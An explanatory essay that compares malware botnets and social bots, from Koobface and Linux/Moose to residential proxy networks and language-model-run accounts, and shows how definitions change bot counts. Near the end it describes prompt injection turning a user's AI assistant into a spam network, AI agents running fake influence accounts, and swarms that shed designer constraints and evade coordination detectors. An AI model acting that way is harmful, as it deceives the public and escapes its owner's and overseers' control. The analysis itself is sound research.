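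Koobface's accounts were social bots even by definitions that require imitating people, and the infected machines running them were bots in the security sense. The software added friends automatically, but registering accounts required solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. Koobface showed these puzzles to people at other infected computers and falsely threatened to restart the machine unless they typed the answer.

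Koobface also posted from the real accounts of people whose computers it had infected, using their browser cookies, small files that keep a person logged in. As far as Thomas and Nicol could tell, it did not steal passwords.

Thomas and Nicol wrote a program that imitated an infected machine and joined the Koobface botnet for a month from 27 January 2010. The control servers gave it the logins of 990 Facebook accounts. The researchers set aside 48 whose login names might have belonged to real people and logged in to the other 942, which had 200,515 friends, or about 213 each. The bots in the Facebook experiment of 2011 averaged 30 friends, though Koobface's accounts may have had longer to collect theirs.

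The accounts sent only 506 messages between November 2009 and February 2010. Thomas and Nicol give two totals for clicks on the links, 137,698 and 157,399. Both are surprisingly high, since 506 messages to 213 friends each would have reached about 108,000 people. The counts came from the link-shortening service bit.ly, so they probably include clicks by people who received the same links from other accounts.

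Thomas and Nicol found 247 hijacked accounts on Twitter, which they recognised by the owners' ordinary tweets before and among the spam. Most sent spam for less than six days. The researchers suggest that spam on Twitter fell in early 2010 because people were cleaning their computers faster than Koobface infected new ones, and that this might also explain the decline on Facebook, where the botnet had fewer machines left to run the fake accounts. If they are right, removing malware from computers reduced social bot activity.

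### Nazbot: infected computers that read tweets

In August 2009 Jose Nazario, a researcher at Arbor Networks, found a Twitter account named upd4t3 that posted single lines of apparent gibberish. The lines were encoded in base64, a standard way of writing data as plain text that anyone can decode. They contained links that infected computers used to download new instructions or malware. Other researchers later named the botnet Nazbot, after Nazario.

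The infected computers didn't need Twitter accounts because they followed upd4t3 by RSS, according to The Register's *Twitter transformed into botnet command channel* (2009). RSS lets programs receive a website's updates without logging in. Nazario could not tell how many machines were following the account. He suspected that at least two other accounts were being used the same way, and he describes upd4t3 as one of a "handful" in ITPro's *Twitter used as command centre to control botnet*.

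Nazbot was a malware botnet that used Twitter as its command and control channel, as earlier botnets had used chat rooms. It's unclear whether the operation included a social bot. A script may have posted the tweets, or the operator may have pasted them in by hand, and either would have worked equally well. The account didn't need to persuade or befriend anyone. Stieglitz and colleagues exclude from their review bots that use social media features without controlling an account, which rules out Nazbot's infected machines.

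Some security researchers nevertheless call this kind of network a "social botnet", a third sense of the term, which doesn't require any social bots. *The Art of Social Bots* uses it this way and lists Nazbot, Koobface, the 102 Facebook profiles and the Syrian network in a table of existing social bots. The table mixes different kinds of things, since the Syrian accounts aren't known to have infected any computers and Nazbot consisted of infected computers without accounts.

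Later designs made the channel harder to close. Flashback, malware for Apple computers, calculated a hashtag and searched for tweets containing it. The operator could post from a new account each time, so Twitter had no single account to suspend. This method is much like Torpig's list of domains and presumably has the same weakness, since anyone who works out the calculation can also watch for the hashtag.

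In an experimental design called Boten ELISA, the malware hid commands inside posts written by the infected computer's owner. The accounts and the posts were genuine, so a platform looking for automated behaviour would have found none.

### Linux/Moose: infected routers behind fake followers

Linux/Moose infected home routers and similar devices by guessing weak passwords. The security company ESET reported in *Linux/Moose* (2015) that the malware stole cookies from unencrypted traffic and that its operators used them to produce fake follows, views and likes. The malware could also forward the operators' traffic, a function that researchers from GoSecure, ESET and the Université de Montréal later studied.

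Paquet-Clouston, Bilodeau and colleagues report in *When Greed for Fame Benefits Large-Scale Botnets* that they set up around twenty decoys that looked like home routers and infected them with the malware. Encrypted traffic soon began to pass through the decoys. The researchers were able to read the requests by having the decoys pose as Instagram and the other sites, using security certificates that the operators' software accepted but a normal browser would have rejected.

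Koobface's machines carried out the tasks they received, but in Linux/Moose the operators' own server logged in to the fake accounts and sent every request. The routers only passed the requests on, so that they seemed to come from ordinary homes. Of the traffic between February and August 2016, 86 per cent went to Instagram and 8 per cent to Twitter.

Of the Instagram requests, 87 per cent were browsing, 11 per cent were follows and 2 per cent were likes. Before following someone, a fake account searched for the person, looked at their profile, and visited its own feed and inbox, as a real user might. This worked well, since 89 per cent of attempted follows succeeded. But the profiles would hardly have fooled anyone, because they had random letters and numbers for names, pictures of plants or buildings, and no posts. The operators were imitating people to get past Instagram's filters rather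 than to deceive its users, a possibility that definitions of a social bot rarely consider.

The team also examined 500 of the accounts that the botnet followed to find out who was paying. They judged 450 to be likely customers because they had many followers and few likes. Most were small businesses, aspiring celebrities and private individuals. Follows cost about 1.1 cents each when bought ten thousand at a time. At that price, a single router, which delivered 1,186 follows a month to likely customers, could bring in up to $13.05 a month. This estimate is based on seven infected devices and the assumption that every such follow was paid for.

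The people who infected the routers may not have run the fake accounts. The routers accepted traffic only from a short list of approved addresses. In *Behind the Scenes*, Bilodeau and Paquet-Clouston (2019) found that each approved address used its own list of fake accounts, and asked whether the botnet's operators were renting it to resellers. If so, Linux/Moose was a malware botnet whose customers ran separate social botnets through the same routers.

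### Chameleon: imitation without a social space

Chameleon, a botnet that the security firm spider.io discovered in February 2013, consisted of more than 120,000 infected Windows computers and had no fake accounts. The computers visited at least 202 websites and loaded more than 9 billion advertisements. Advertisers mistook the visits for those of real people and paid about $6 million a month, or roughly $50 per infected machine.

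To pass as a person, the Chameleon malware moved the mouse pointer around pages and ran the same scripts as a normal browser. It restarted when a session crashed. It imitated a person more closely than the Syrian network did, but its visits were visible only to the software that counts advertising views. Chameleon posted nothing and no user could reply to it, so it contained no social bots under any definition that requires a social space.

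The same business continues on television boxes. *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that infected boxes were recording views of advertisements that nobody had seen.

### Residential proxies, step by step

Linux/Moose's operators infected routers to get access to home internet connections. Today they could rent that access from a residential proxy service, which sends its customers' traffic through households' connections.

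1. The provider gets its code onto devices in people's homes. Claremont Graduate University (2025) lists three routes for BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of Android devices. The code was on the device before sale, or the device fetched it from a server when the owner first switched it on, or the owner installed an app from an unofficial store. App makers can also add a proxy company's ready-made package of code, called a software development kit, to their products.
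2. The device contacts the provider's servers and becomes an "exit node", a point from which other people's traffic leaves for the wider internet.
3. The provider sells access, directly or through resellers that use their own brand names.
4. A customer sends a request to the provider, which passes it to one of the devices, and the device sends it to the website. The website sees the household's internet address and sends its answer back along the same path.

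Customers pay for this because website operators are much more suspicious of traffic from data centres than of traffic from homes. Customers can also spread requests over many addresses or appear to be in another country.

Running an exit node doesn't by itself make a device part of a malware botnet, since some people knowingly install an app that pays them for spare bandwidth. The difference is whether the owner gave informed consent, which was the issue in the NetNut case. NetNut was a large proxy service owned by Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq. Researchers had linked it to a botnet they called Popa, made up mostly of cheap smart TVs and streaming boxes. Alarum disputed that NetNut was a botnet, as Krebs (2026) reports in *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*. But technical reviews found that the apps carrying its code gave users no clear notice or request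 for consent, according to Poireault (2026) in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*.

On 2 July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of domains connected with the network. Google (2026), which took part, estimated that the network contained at least two million devices. It also disabled Google accounts that NetNut had been using to control the devices, much as Nazbot's operator had used Twitter. After the seizure, Alarum said it would cooperate with law enforcement.

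Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) reports that XCPE infected more than 1.3 million set-top boxes and concludes with high confidence that their maker, Videostrong Technology, built the backdoor and ran the botnet for profit. Videostrong sold access to criminal affiliates, whose software enrolled the boxes in proxy networks, committed advertising fraud or installed further malware. Google expected that taking down the affiliates' control domains would cut off at least 10 million more devices. These had been infected with the affiliates' software in other ways, so they are not part of the XCPE total.

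Videostrong's boxes had to pass Google's security tests. Krebs (2026) explains in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that the company got around them by loading the malware immediately after the owner first started the box. Google says it has since fixed this weakness.

Criminals can also use proxy networks to build other botnets. They used connections rented from IPIDEA, which was NetNut's biggest competitor at the time, to reach inside people's home networks and infect other devices there. This is how KimWolf got behind so many firewalls.

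### Do fake accounts run on rented home connections?

The FBI (2026) made the clearest official statement in a public notice of 12 March, writing that residential proxies "are used to create fake social media, e-commerce, and email accounts". It didn't link this to a particular network or say how common it is.

Other evidence shows that criminals have the tools to do this. Trend Micro's *The Rise of Residential Proxies Appendix* describes software modules that create accounts automatically and receive the text-message codes that websites send to new users. A criminal organisation called Lemon Group could install its own modules on Android phones and other devices infected before sale. Bilodeau and Clouston (2022), in *Social Media Manipulation Update 2022*, describe a supply chain for fake engagement in which software manages the fake accounts and residential proxies provide the connections.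 Using decoy computers, they also caught an intruder who made money by supplying connections to proxy companies.

Linux/Moose is still the best direct evidence, because researchers read its traffic and counted the 1,732 Instagram accounts behind it. But Linux/Moose was a malware botnet with a proxy function, not a commercial service like NetNut.

The evidence is thinner for the 2026 networks. Google counted 316 groups of attackers using suspected NetNut exit nodes in one week of June. It describes them breaking into victims' systems, reaching their own servers and trying common passwords on many accounts. Krebs adds scraping, advertising fraud and account takeover, but account takeover produces hijacked accounts, not fake ones. The software on XCPE boxes was mostly used for proxies and bandwidth sharing, with some advertising fraud, according to *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies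 on home Android TV boxes* (2026).

IPIDEA, which Google disrupted in January 2026, comes a little closer. More than 550 groups had used its exit nodes, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Google's analysis, as quoted in Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026), includes "information operations threat actors" among its users. These groups try to influence public opinion, often with fake accounts. But such a group might equally use a proxy to hide its location while it breaks into a politician's email, so this doesn't show that fake accounts ran through IPIDEA.

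Synthient, a company that tracks proxy services, measured where IPIDEA's traffic went during one February. Advertising fraud, attacks on devices in the same home and attempts to log in with stolen passwords were far ahead of everything else. This doesn't rule out fake accounts, since registering one takes very little traffic compared with scraping a website, and Synthient notes that a single high-paying customer can change the overall mix of traffic. Given what the FBI says about proxies in general, some customers of NetNut and of the services on XCPE boxes quite likely ran social bots, but no one has published evidence of it for either network.

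### Which concept applies, and who can act

| Operation and part | Concept | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Koobface: infected computers | Malware botnet | Owners, internet providers, police |
| Koobface: registered profiles | Social botnet | Facebook |
| Koobface: owners' own accounts | Hijacked accounts | The platform, together with the owner, who has to clean the computer |
| Nazbot: infected computers | Malware botnet | Owners, internet providers, police |
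| Nazbot: the account upd4t3 | Command and control | Twitter |
| Linux/Moose: routers | Malware botnet used as a proxy | Owners, internet providers, router makers |
| Linux/Moose: Instagram profiles | Social botnet | Instagram |
| Chameleon: infected computers | Malware botnet, with no social bots | Owners, advertising companies |
| NetNut/Popa and XCPE: home devices | Malware botnet, where owners did not consent | Police, Google, device makers, internet providers |
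| Any fake accounts that proxy customers run | Social botnet | The platform that hosts the accounts |

Acting against one part of such an operation often leaves the rest working. Thomas and Nicol recovered more than 30,000 working Gmail accounts from Koobface's control servers, and the operators had linked only 990 of them to Facebook profiles. If Facebook had deleted all 990 profiles, the operators would still have had about 29,000 email accounts they could use to create new ones.

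Facebook and Twitter also checked links against lists of known malicious sites, but too slowly. About 81 per cent of clicks came within two days of a link's posting, and in a test of 544 malicious addresses, Google's list had caught only 74 by then. The researchers also used bit.ly to disguise 500 addresses that both platforms already blocked, and neither platform flagged any of the shortened links.

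According to Deibert and Rohozinski (2011), in *Tracking Koobface*, researchers who investigated Koobface in 2010 reported 500,000 fraudulent Google accounts and 20,000 Facebook accounts to the companies. Nobody was arrested, although the operators had earned more than $2 million in a year, mostly in fractions of a cent at a time. Villeneuve (2010), in *Koobface*, attributes the lack of arrests to the spread of victims over many countries, which made the crime look minor to the police in each of them.

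Instagram suspended 72 per cent of the Linux/Moose accounts within the six months of the study, but this did not help the owners of the infected routers. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues think the police had little interest because fake follows have "no direct victims". This overlooks the owners, because a stranger was using their connections and Instagram might well come to distrust their IP addresses.

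The proxy trade is even harder to shut down, because the people who infect the devices, sell the connections and run any accounts may never have met. Google found that when it damages one provider's network, the provider buys capacity from its competitors and resells it. Customers who run fake accounts may therefore notice only that their connections come from a different supplier.

Owners of infected devices have few good options. In July, Google advised people to check that a television box was certified, but some XCPE boxes were certified. A week after announcing the XCPE takedown, Google had still not published instructions for removing the malware from boxes already in people's homes.

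## Does an account run by a language model fit the older concept?

In 2017, Grimme and colleagues still needed people to write the posts for their fake Twitter profiles. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can write fluently on request, makes those writers unnecessary. It doesn't follow that every account with AI-written posts is a bot, because that depends on how the operator divides the work between people and software. Four arrangements are worth keeping apart:

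- In a drafted account, a person asks a model for text and posts it by hand.
- In a scripted account, a program posts what the model writes, following rules that the operator set in advance.
- In an agent account, an AI agent decides what to post, when and to whom. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps.
- A labelled account states openly that an AI writes its posts. Either a script or an agent may run it.

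### AI-written text without automation

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign that used the company's models. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind both, but much of what it found was unrelated to social bots.

The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They controlled a sham research organisation in Latin America, apparently through an invented persona, Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the organisation's local employees did genuine research without knowing whom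 they worked for. The operators did use ChatGPT to write some campaign material, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They also claimed to have emailed schools in Lima in May 2026, posing as the education authority and asking for events that referred to a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, though OpenAI warns that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

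In the Iranian campaign, the operators posed as seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the emails to editors. These fake journalists were sockpuppets. Their text was fluent, their identities were false and their intent was unfriendly, but people operated them, so definitions that require automation don't cover them.

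The Iranian operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which a person may have pasted in or a script may have posted. OpenAI sees what its users ask for, but presumably not how the text reaches a platform, so it can't easily tell which. Requests for code are a better clue. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for programs to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. This suggests scripted accounts, although asking for a program doesn't prove that anyone ran it. A network of romance scammers that targeted young men in Indonesia used both manual prompting and an automated chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

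### The fox8 network: scripts with better words

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) documents a network of scripted accounts on Twitter. Yang and Menczer found it because its operator failed to filter out ChatGPT's refusals, so some bots tweeted stock replies containing the phrase "as an AI language model". A search for the phrase between October 2022 and April 2023 returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

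Most of those accounts were probably not bots. Yang and Menczer checked a sample of 100 by hand and judged that 76 belonged to people who were posting or retweeting ChatGPT's output. So even a chatbot's refusal message in an account's posts is weak evidence that software runs the account.

Yang and Menczer noticed that many of the likely bots linked to the same three websites. The sites were made to look like news outlets, carried articles copied from real ones and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer found that 1,140 of the 9,112 accounts linked to at least one of the sites, and they named the network fox8 after one of them. If their sample of 100 was typical, about 2,200 of the accounts were bots, and fox8 made up roughly half of these. The network may have been larger, because this search could not find accounts that never posted a refusal.

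The fox8 accounts were much better disguised than those in the Syrian network. They posted stolen selfies, and most were more than seven years old. They averaged about 150 tweets in total, fewer than a typical core account in the Syrian network posted in a day. They mixed original tweets (26 per cent), replies (36 per cent), and retweets and quotes (38 per cent). But the mix was suspiciously similar from one account to the next, while real people's habits varied widely. Yang and Menczer suspect that a single program chose each account's next action according to fixed probabilities, and that ChatGPT only supplied the words.

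The operator's aims are harder to establish. Of 1,205 tweets that revealed the accounts to be bots, 81 per cent were refusals to write something harmful. Yang and Menczer point out that this figure overstates how often the bots were told to write harmful things, since an instruction to write something pleasant rarely triggers a refusal. Most of what the accounts shared was about cryptocurrency.

Botometer, an existing program that scores Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features, rated nearly all the fox8 accounts as human. OpenAI's detector of AI-written text did better when Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets. It reached an F1 score of 0.84 on a test set with equal numbers of bots and people, where 1 would mean no missed bots and no false alarms.

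Yang and Menczer then applied the same threshold to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, and the method flagged 815 of them, or 41 per cent. They thought that bots using language models were still rare. If 1 per cent of the random accounts, about 20, had been such bots, at least 795 of the 815 flags would have been wrong. They examined the 250 accounts with the highest scores, and only a few looked suspicious. Many had scored highly because they had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave even the word "amen" more than 60 out of 100.

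### The Reddit experiment: a person in the loop

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team secretly posted AI-generated comments there from dozens of accounts. Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments, with invented identities that included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

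PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, citing New Scientist, reports that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as those of human users. The figure is hard to assess because the team chose not to publish its results. Part of the effect may have come from the invented life stories, since readers probably give more weight to a comment about sexual assault if they think a survivor wrote it. The experiment shows that AI-written personas could take part in a closely moderated forum for four months. Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025) reports that no one in the community flagged them in that time.

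The moderators called the study psychological manipulation. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project (Ho, 2025). The university initially stood by its approval, although the lead researcher received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university later promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such studies.

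These accounts clearly broke ChangeMyView's rule against undisclosed AI. If a researcher approved every comment, it is debatable whether they also broke its rule against automated accounts. They would count as social bots under the definition by Grimme and colleagues, which includes partly automated accounts, but probably not under Ferrara's stricter one. The researchers said their purpose was to study the dangers of persuasive AI, so a definition that required malice would exclude the accounts.

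Users would have been angry even if a team of students had typed the same false life stories by hand, but some of the anger was about AI itself. The moderators wrote, "People do not come here to discuss their views with AI", as quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

### Agents that run the whole account

Yang and Menczer predicted in 2023 that bots would start making their own decisions. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that this had begun. According to its article, republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), groups in Iran, China and Israel released hundreds of AI agents that opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics, and coordinated their messages. U.S. officials called it one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models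 had handled every stage of a campaign.

In the Iranian campaign, which the officials attributed to the state, the accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities and tagged journalists and politicians in comments that spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. The officials and the researchers called the campaigns crude. The evidence is limited because the officials were anonymous and the article doesn't estimate whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind.

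Reports of one Israeli campaign also conflict on how much the agents did. A U.S. security official said that agents working for IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, had created thousands of accounts to comment on Israel's coming election. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and then gave them to agents. In *NYT*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, Sellek describes the work as defensive research and says the comments were not very successful at boosting engagement. If Sellek is right about the purchase, people still obtained the accounts, which is the step platforms try hardest to prevent.

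Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, had already proposed a concept for operations of this kind. A malicious AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions:

1. The agents keep persistent identities and memories.
2. They coordinate toward shared goals while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's replies.
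4. They need little human oversight.
5. They can operate across several platforms.

The campaigns in the Times article seem to meet the conditions on oversight and platforms, and at least part of the condition on coordination. It is unknown whether the agents remembered earlier conversations or adjusted to what readers liked, and the word "crude" doesn't suggest that they did. The full concept is still mostly a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional.

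None of the five conditions includes passing for human, though Schroeder and colleagues clearly expect it, and only the word "malicious" refers to intent. They also use the older vocabulary loosely, calling the Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation a "human-driven botnet" although it used no infected machines and people ran most of the accounts. "Sockpuppets" would be clearer. The example does explain why they worry about automation. Only 1 per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and they think this was partly because human labour was expensive and slow.

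### Accounts that say they are AI

Yang and Menczer mention an earlier dataset of 23 Twitter accounts whose profiles disclosed that algorithms generated their tweets. Some used GPT-2, an early language model, and others used much cruder methods. All of these accounts are social bots under any definition based on automation. Schroeder and colleagues treat openly disclosed AI as a grey area. They think a tool that doesn't impersonate anyone might help people join public debate when they have little time or don't write the language well.

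A label removes one kind of deception, because readers know what they are replying to, but other harms remain possible. A labelled agent that answers every post in a forum could still drown out the members, and a labelled account can spread a false story.

### Which criterion stops working?

| Arrangement | Automation | Writes like a person | Claims to be a person | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
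| Drafted | None in the posting | Yes | Usually, and sometimes falsely | Any |
| Scripted | Posting, by fixed rules | Yes | Sometimes | Any |
| Agent | Posting and decisions | Yes | Sometimes | Any |
| Labelled | Posting, sometimes decisions | Yes | No | Any |

Stieglitz and colleagues sorted bots by how closely they imitate people, but fluent writing no longer distinguishes one kind from another because it now takes little effort to produce. An operator can now give a weather feed a chatty style, which would put it in the same group as covert personas. Meanwhile, a paid troll, who was never a bot, may be posting text that a model wrote. Someone who judges accounts by how human the writing seems will therefore group together accounts that have little in common, and will probably also accuse some real people who write stiffly of being bots.

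Covert accounts still differ from labelled ones in claiming to be people, but that claim is now harder to check. The fox8 accounts had selfies and histories, and an agent can keep answering questions about an invented biography.

An operator's intent is as useful a criterion as it was for earlier bots, and just as hard to observe. IntelEye's accounts posted both for and against the Israeli prime minister, which could have been a test of the technology or an attempt to inflame an argument.

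Automation is still the clearest dividing line in principle, because it separates the Iranian journalists from fox8 regardless of what either wrote. But outsiders used to infer automation partly from repetitive text, and that clue is disappearing. Some researchers now look for groups of messages instead. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) planted GPT-written messages in real streams of posts, trained detectors on them, and combined the detectors' results across users, topics and periods of time. The method recovered the planted campaigns and, in data from the 2024 U.S. presidential election, detected growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

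The election result should be read cautiously, because nobody knows for certain where the real posts came from, whereas Grimme knew the origin of the planted ones. The amount of AI-written text also doesn't show how many accounts are bots. Three-quarters of the accounts in Yang and Menczer's sample were probably people, and far more people use language models now than in early 2023. Volunteers who ask a chatbot for a post supporting their candidate on the evening of a debate could look much like a small coordinated campaign.

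### The same actors with better language, or something new?

There is a good case that nothing fundamental has changed. Abokhodair and colleagues did not specify how an automated social actor chooses its words, and a language-model agent fits their definition better than the Syrian accounts did. Bots that open their own accounts are not new either, since machines infected with Koobface were already registering Facebook profiles in 2010. OpenAI wrote that the Russian and Iranian campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Across the 30 covert operations OpenAI had exposed in two and a half years, those that got stories into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts, according to Bot Mutiny. If so, better bots may not matter as much as people fear. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, also considers it an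 open question whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns change public opinion, even though AI can increase their quantity and quality.

However, groups that want agents without safeguards can run an open model on their own hardware, as the Times reports they did, and OpenAI would never see them. The operations OpenAI exposes may therefore be the more old-fashioned ones.

The argument for a new category is that the operator has less control over what the accounts do. In the fox8 network, the operator's rules explain the accounts' behaviour, so an investigator who obtained the program would understand the operation. An operator who tells an agent to make voters distrust a candidate sets only the goal. The agent chooses whom to approach and what to say, and it may do things the operator neither planned nor knows about. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that groups of agents could also develop their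 own norms and drop the constraints their designers built in. Investigators would then learn little by tracing commands, because few commands would exist.

Most detection methods look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, so they might miss ten thousand agents that share a goal but each have a different style. Schroeder and colleagues still recommend searching for unusual coordination, but they expect attackers to respond by copying the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements.

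The first view is right about the definition. A covert agent account is a social bot under all five definitions compared earlier, so classifying it doesn't require a new term. The second view is right that the old term doesn't help investigators when an operator doesn't know what the bots are doing. Treating autonomy as part of how a bot works, varying by degree, would accommodate both views. The case for a separate category would be stronger if there were proof that agents had pursued something their operator never asked for, but neither the Times article nor OpenAI's reports describe such a campaign.

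### An agent in somebody's own account

The contrast between infected machines and social bots is hardest to apply to a case with no fake account. In a hypothetical example, a choir director installs an AI assistant on her laptop and lets it use her browser, where she is logged in to Facebook. If she reads every reply before it goes out, the assistant only drafts her messages. If she tells it to answer anyone who asks about rehearsals, it runs part of her real account with her permission and in her name, while her friends think they are talking to her. Definitions based on automation would count the account as at least partly a bot, but anyone looking for false identities would find none.

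To Facebook, this traffic might look much like the traffic from Koobface's victims, because both come from the owner's computer and existing login. A platform can't observe that the choir director consented and Koobface's victims did not.

A stranger could subvert the assistant in two ways, the first of which is malware. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI has fixed a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that could have let malware already on the computer take over the app and read its chat logs. The older terms fit such an attack well, because the machine is infected in the ordinary sense and, if the malware posted through the assistant, the Facebook account would be hijacked.

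The other way needs no malware. The stranger hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the assistant reads them while doing its job and obeys them as if they came from its owner. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The assistant might then send a scam link to the whole choir. The choir director permitted the program, so on a strict reading of the definition by Livingood and colleagues, her laptop is not a bot. But she never agreed to what the program is now doing. The sensible reading depends on whose orders the software is following as well as how it got there.

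If ten thousand assistants read the same page and followed instructions hidden in it, they would form a network that takes remote instructions without the owners' consent, like a malware botnet, and posts and replies through social media accounts under one operator, like a social botnet. But an antivirus scan would find no malicious file, and suspending the accounts would punish ten thousand real people. The company that makes the assistant could probably stop the attack fastest, by blocking the hidden instructions for every user at once. If the assistant runs on an open model on the owner's own computer, there may be no company that can do this.

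## How does the choice of definition change what researchers count?

When someone reports that a certain percentage of accounts are bots, the number depends on a definition that readers may never see. To show how much the definition matters, suppose a researcher knows the full truth about 1,000 accounts:

- 40 are covert personas, in which software runs an invented person.
- 60 are open feeds, such as weather or news accounts that post automatically and pretend nothing.
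- 50 are partly automated, because their owners write some posts and leave the rest to software.
- 30 are sockpuppets, false identities that people run by hand.
- 820 are ordinary users who write everything themselves.

| What the researcher counts | Accounts included | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any automation | Personas, feeds, partly automated | 150 | 15% |
| Full automation | Personas, feeds | 100 | 10% |
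| Automation with a false persona | Personas | 40 | 4% |
| False identity, however run | Personas, sockpuppets | 70 | 7% |

All four counts are correct, and the largest is nearly four times the smallest. The 150 automated accounts and the 70 false identities have only 40 accounts in common, so using the number of automated accounts to estimate how many people on the platform are fake would give more than twice the right answer and still miss all the sockpuppets. None of the counts includes infected machines. Some of the 820 ordinary users may well have one at home, which would matter to someone measuring a malware botnet but doesn't change the table.

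The share of bots also depends on which accounts researchers include in the total. When Elon Musk was trying to get out of buying Twitter in 2022, the company said that fewer than 5 per cent of its "monetizable" users were bots, and Musk said the share was much higher. Monetizable users are roughly those to whom Twitter could show advertisements, which excludes feeds that post through the programming interface. Without the 60 feeds, the sample has 940 accounts, and covert personas make up 4.3 per cent of them. A company could therefore truthfully report that under 5 per cent of its users were bots while a researcher truthfully reported 15 per cent for the same platform.

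Counting posts instead of accounts changes the result again. If each feed posts once an hour and every other account posts once a day, the feeds make up 6 per cent of the accounts but write 1,440 of the day's 2,380 posts, or 61 per cent. So the Pew Research Center's 2018 finding that automated accounts had posted two-thirds of tweeted links to popular websites isn't very alarming.

### How a program scores one account

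On a real platform, nobody outside the company has a definitive list of which accounts are bots, so researchers rely on detection software. The best-known is Botometer, which rated nearly all the fox8 accounts as human. Indiana University has run it as a free service since 2014. It assesses accounts individually, and *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) describes how it scored Twitter users.

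Botometer converted an account's recent activity into numbers, called features, that described the content and mood of its tweets, the timing of its posts, and its network of contacts. The developers had trained the program on accounts labelled "bot" or "human" using a random forest. This algorithm builds many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and combines their results. Botometer gave each account a score between 0 and 1, where a high score meant that the account resembled the ones labelled as bots.

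Botometer gives each account a score, so to count bots a researcher has to choose a threshold and treat every account above it as a bot. Botometer has no official threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, found that Pew had used 0.43 and that a study of German party followers had used 0.76. They also requested scores for the same accounts every day for three months. With a threshold of 0.76, 27 per cent of a set of openly labelled bots were classified as bots on some days and as humans on others.

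The program learns its definition of a bot from the labels, so it depends on what the people who labelled the accounts had in mind. Botometer's developers define a bot as a partly or fully automated account. But Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, point out that the largest group of "bots" in its training data consisted of spammy accounts from 2009 and 2010, whose collectors had called them "content polluters" and never claimed that they were automated. To some extent, then, Botometer measured how much an account resembled those spammy accounts.

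Labelling accounts by hand is also unreliable. Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, showed 1,095 people threads that mixed posts by humans with posts by language-model personas. Participants correctly identified which kind a post was only 42 per cent of the time. Older bots were presumably easier to spot, but a bot that fools the labellers goes into the training data as a human.

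### Looking for groups, and what only the platform can see

Group-level detection compares accounts with one another, for example by looking for accounts that keep retweeting the same posts within seconds of each other. One person who does this to a favourite politician's tweets isn't suspicious, but 300 accounts that do it in step for a month are. Many of these methods are unsupervised, meaning they need no labelled examples. Each finds only a specific pattern, as *Botometer 101* (2022) notes, so a detector of synchronised retweeting would probably miss bots that only follow people.

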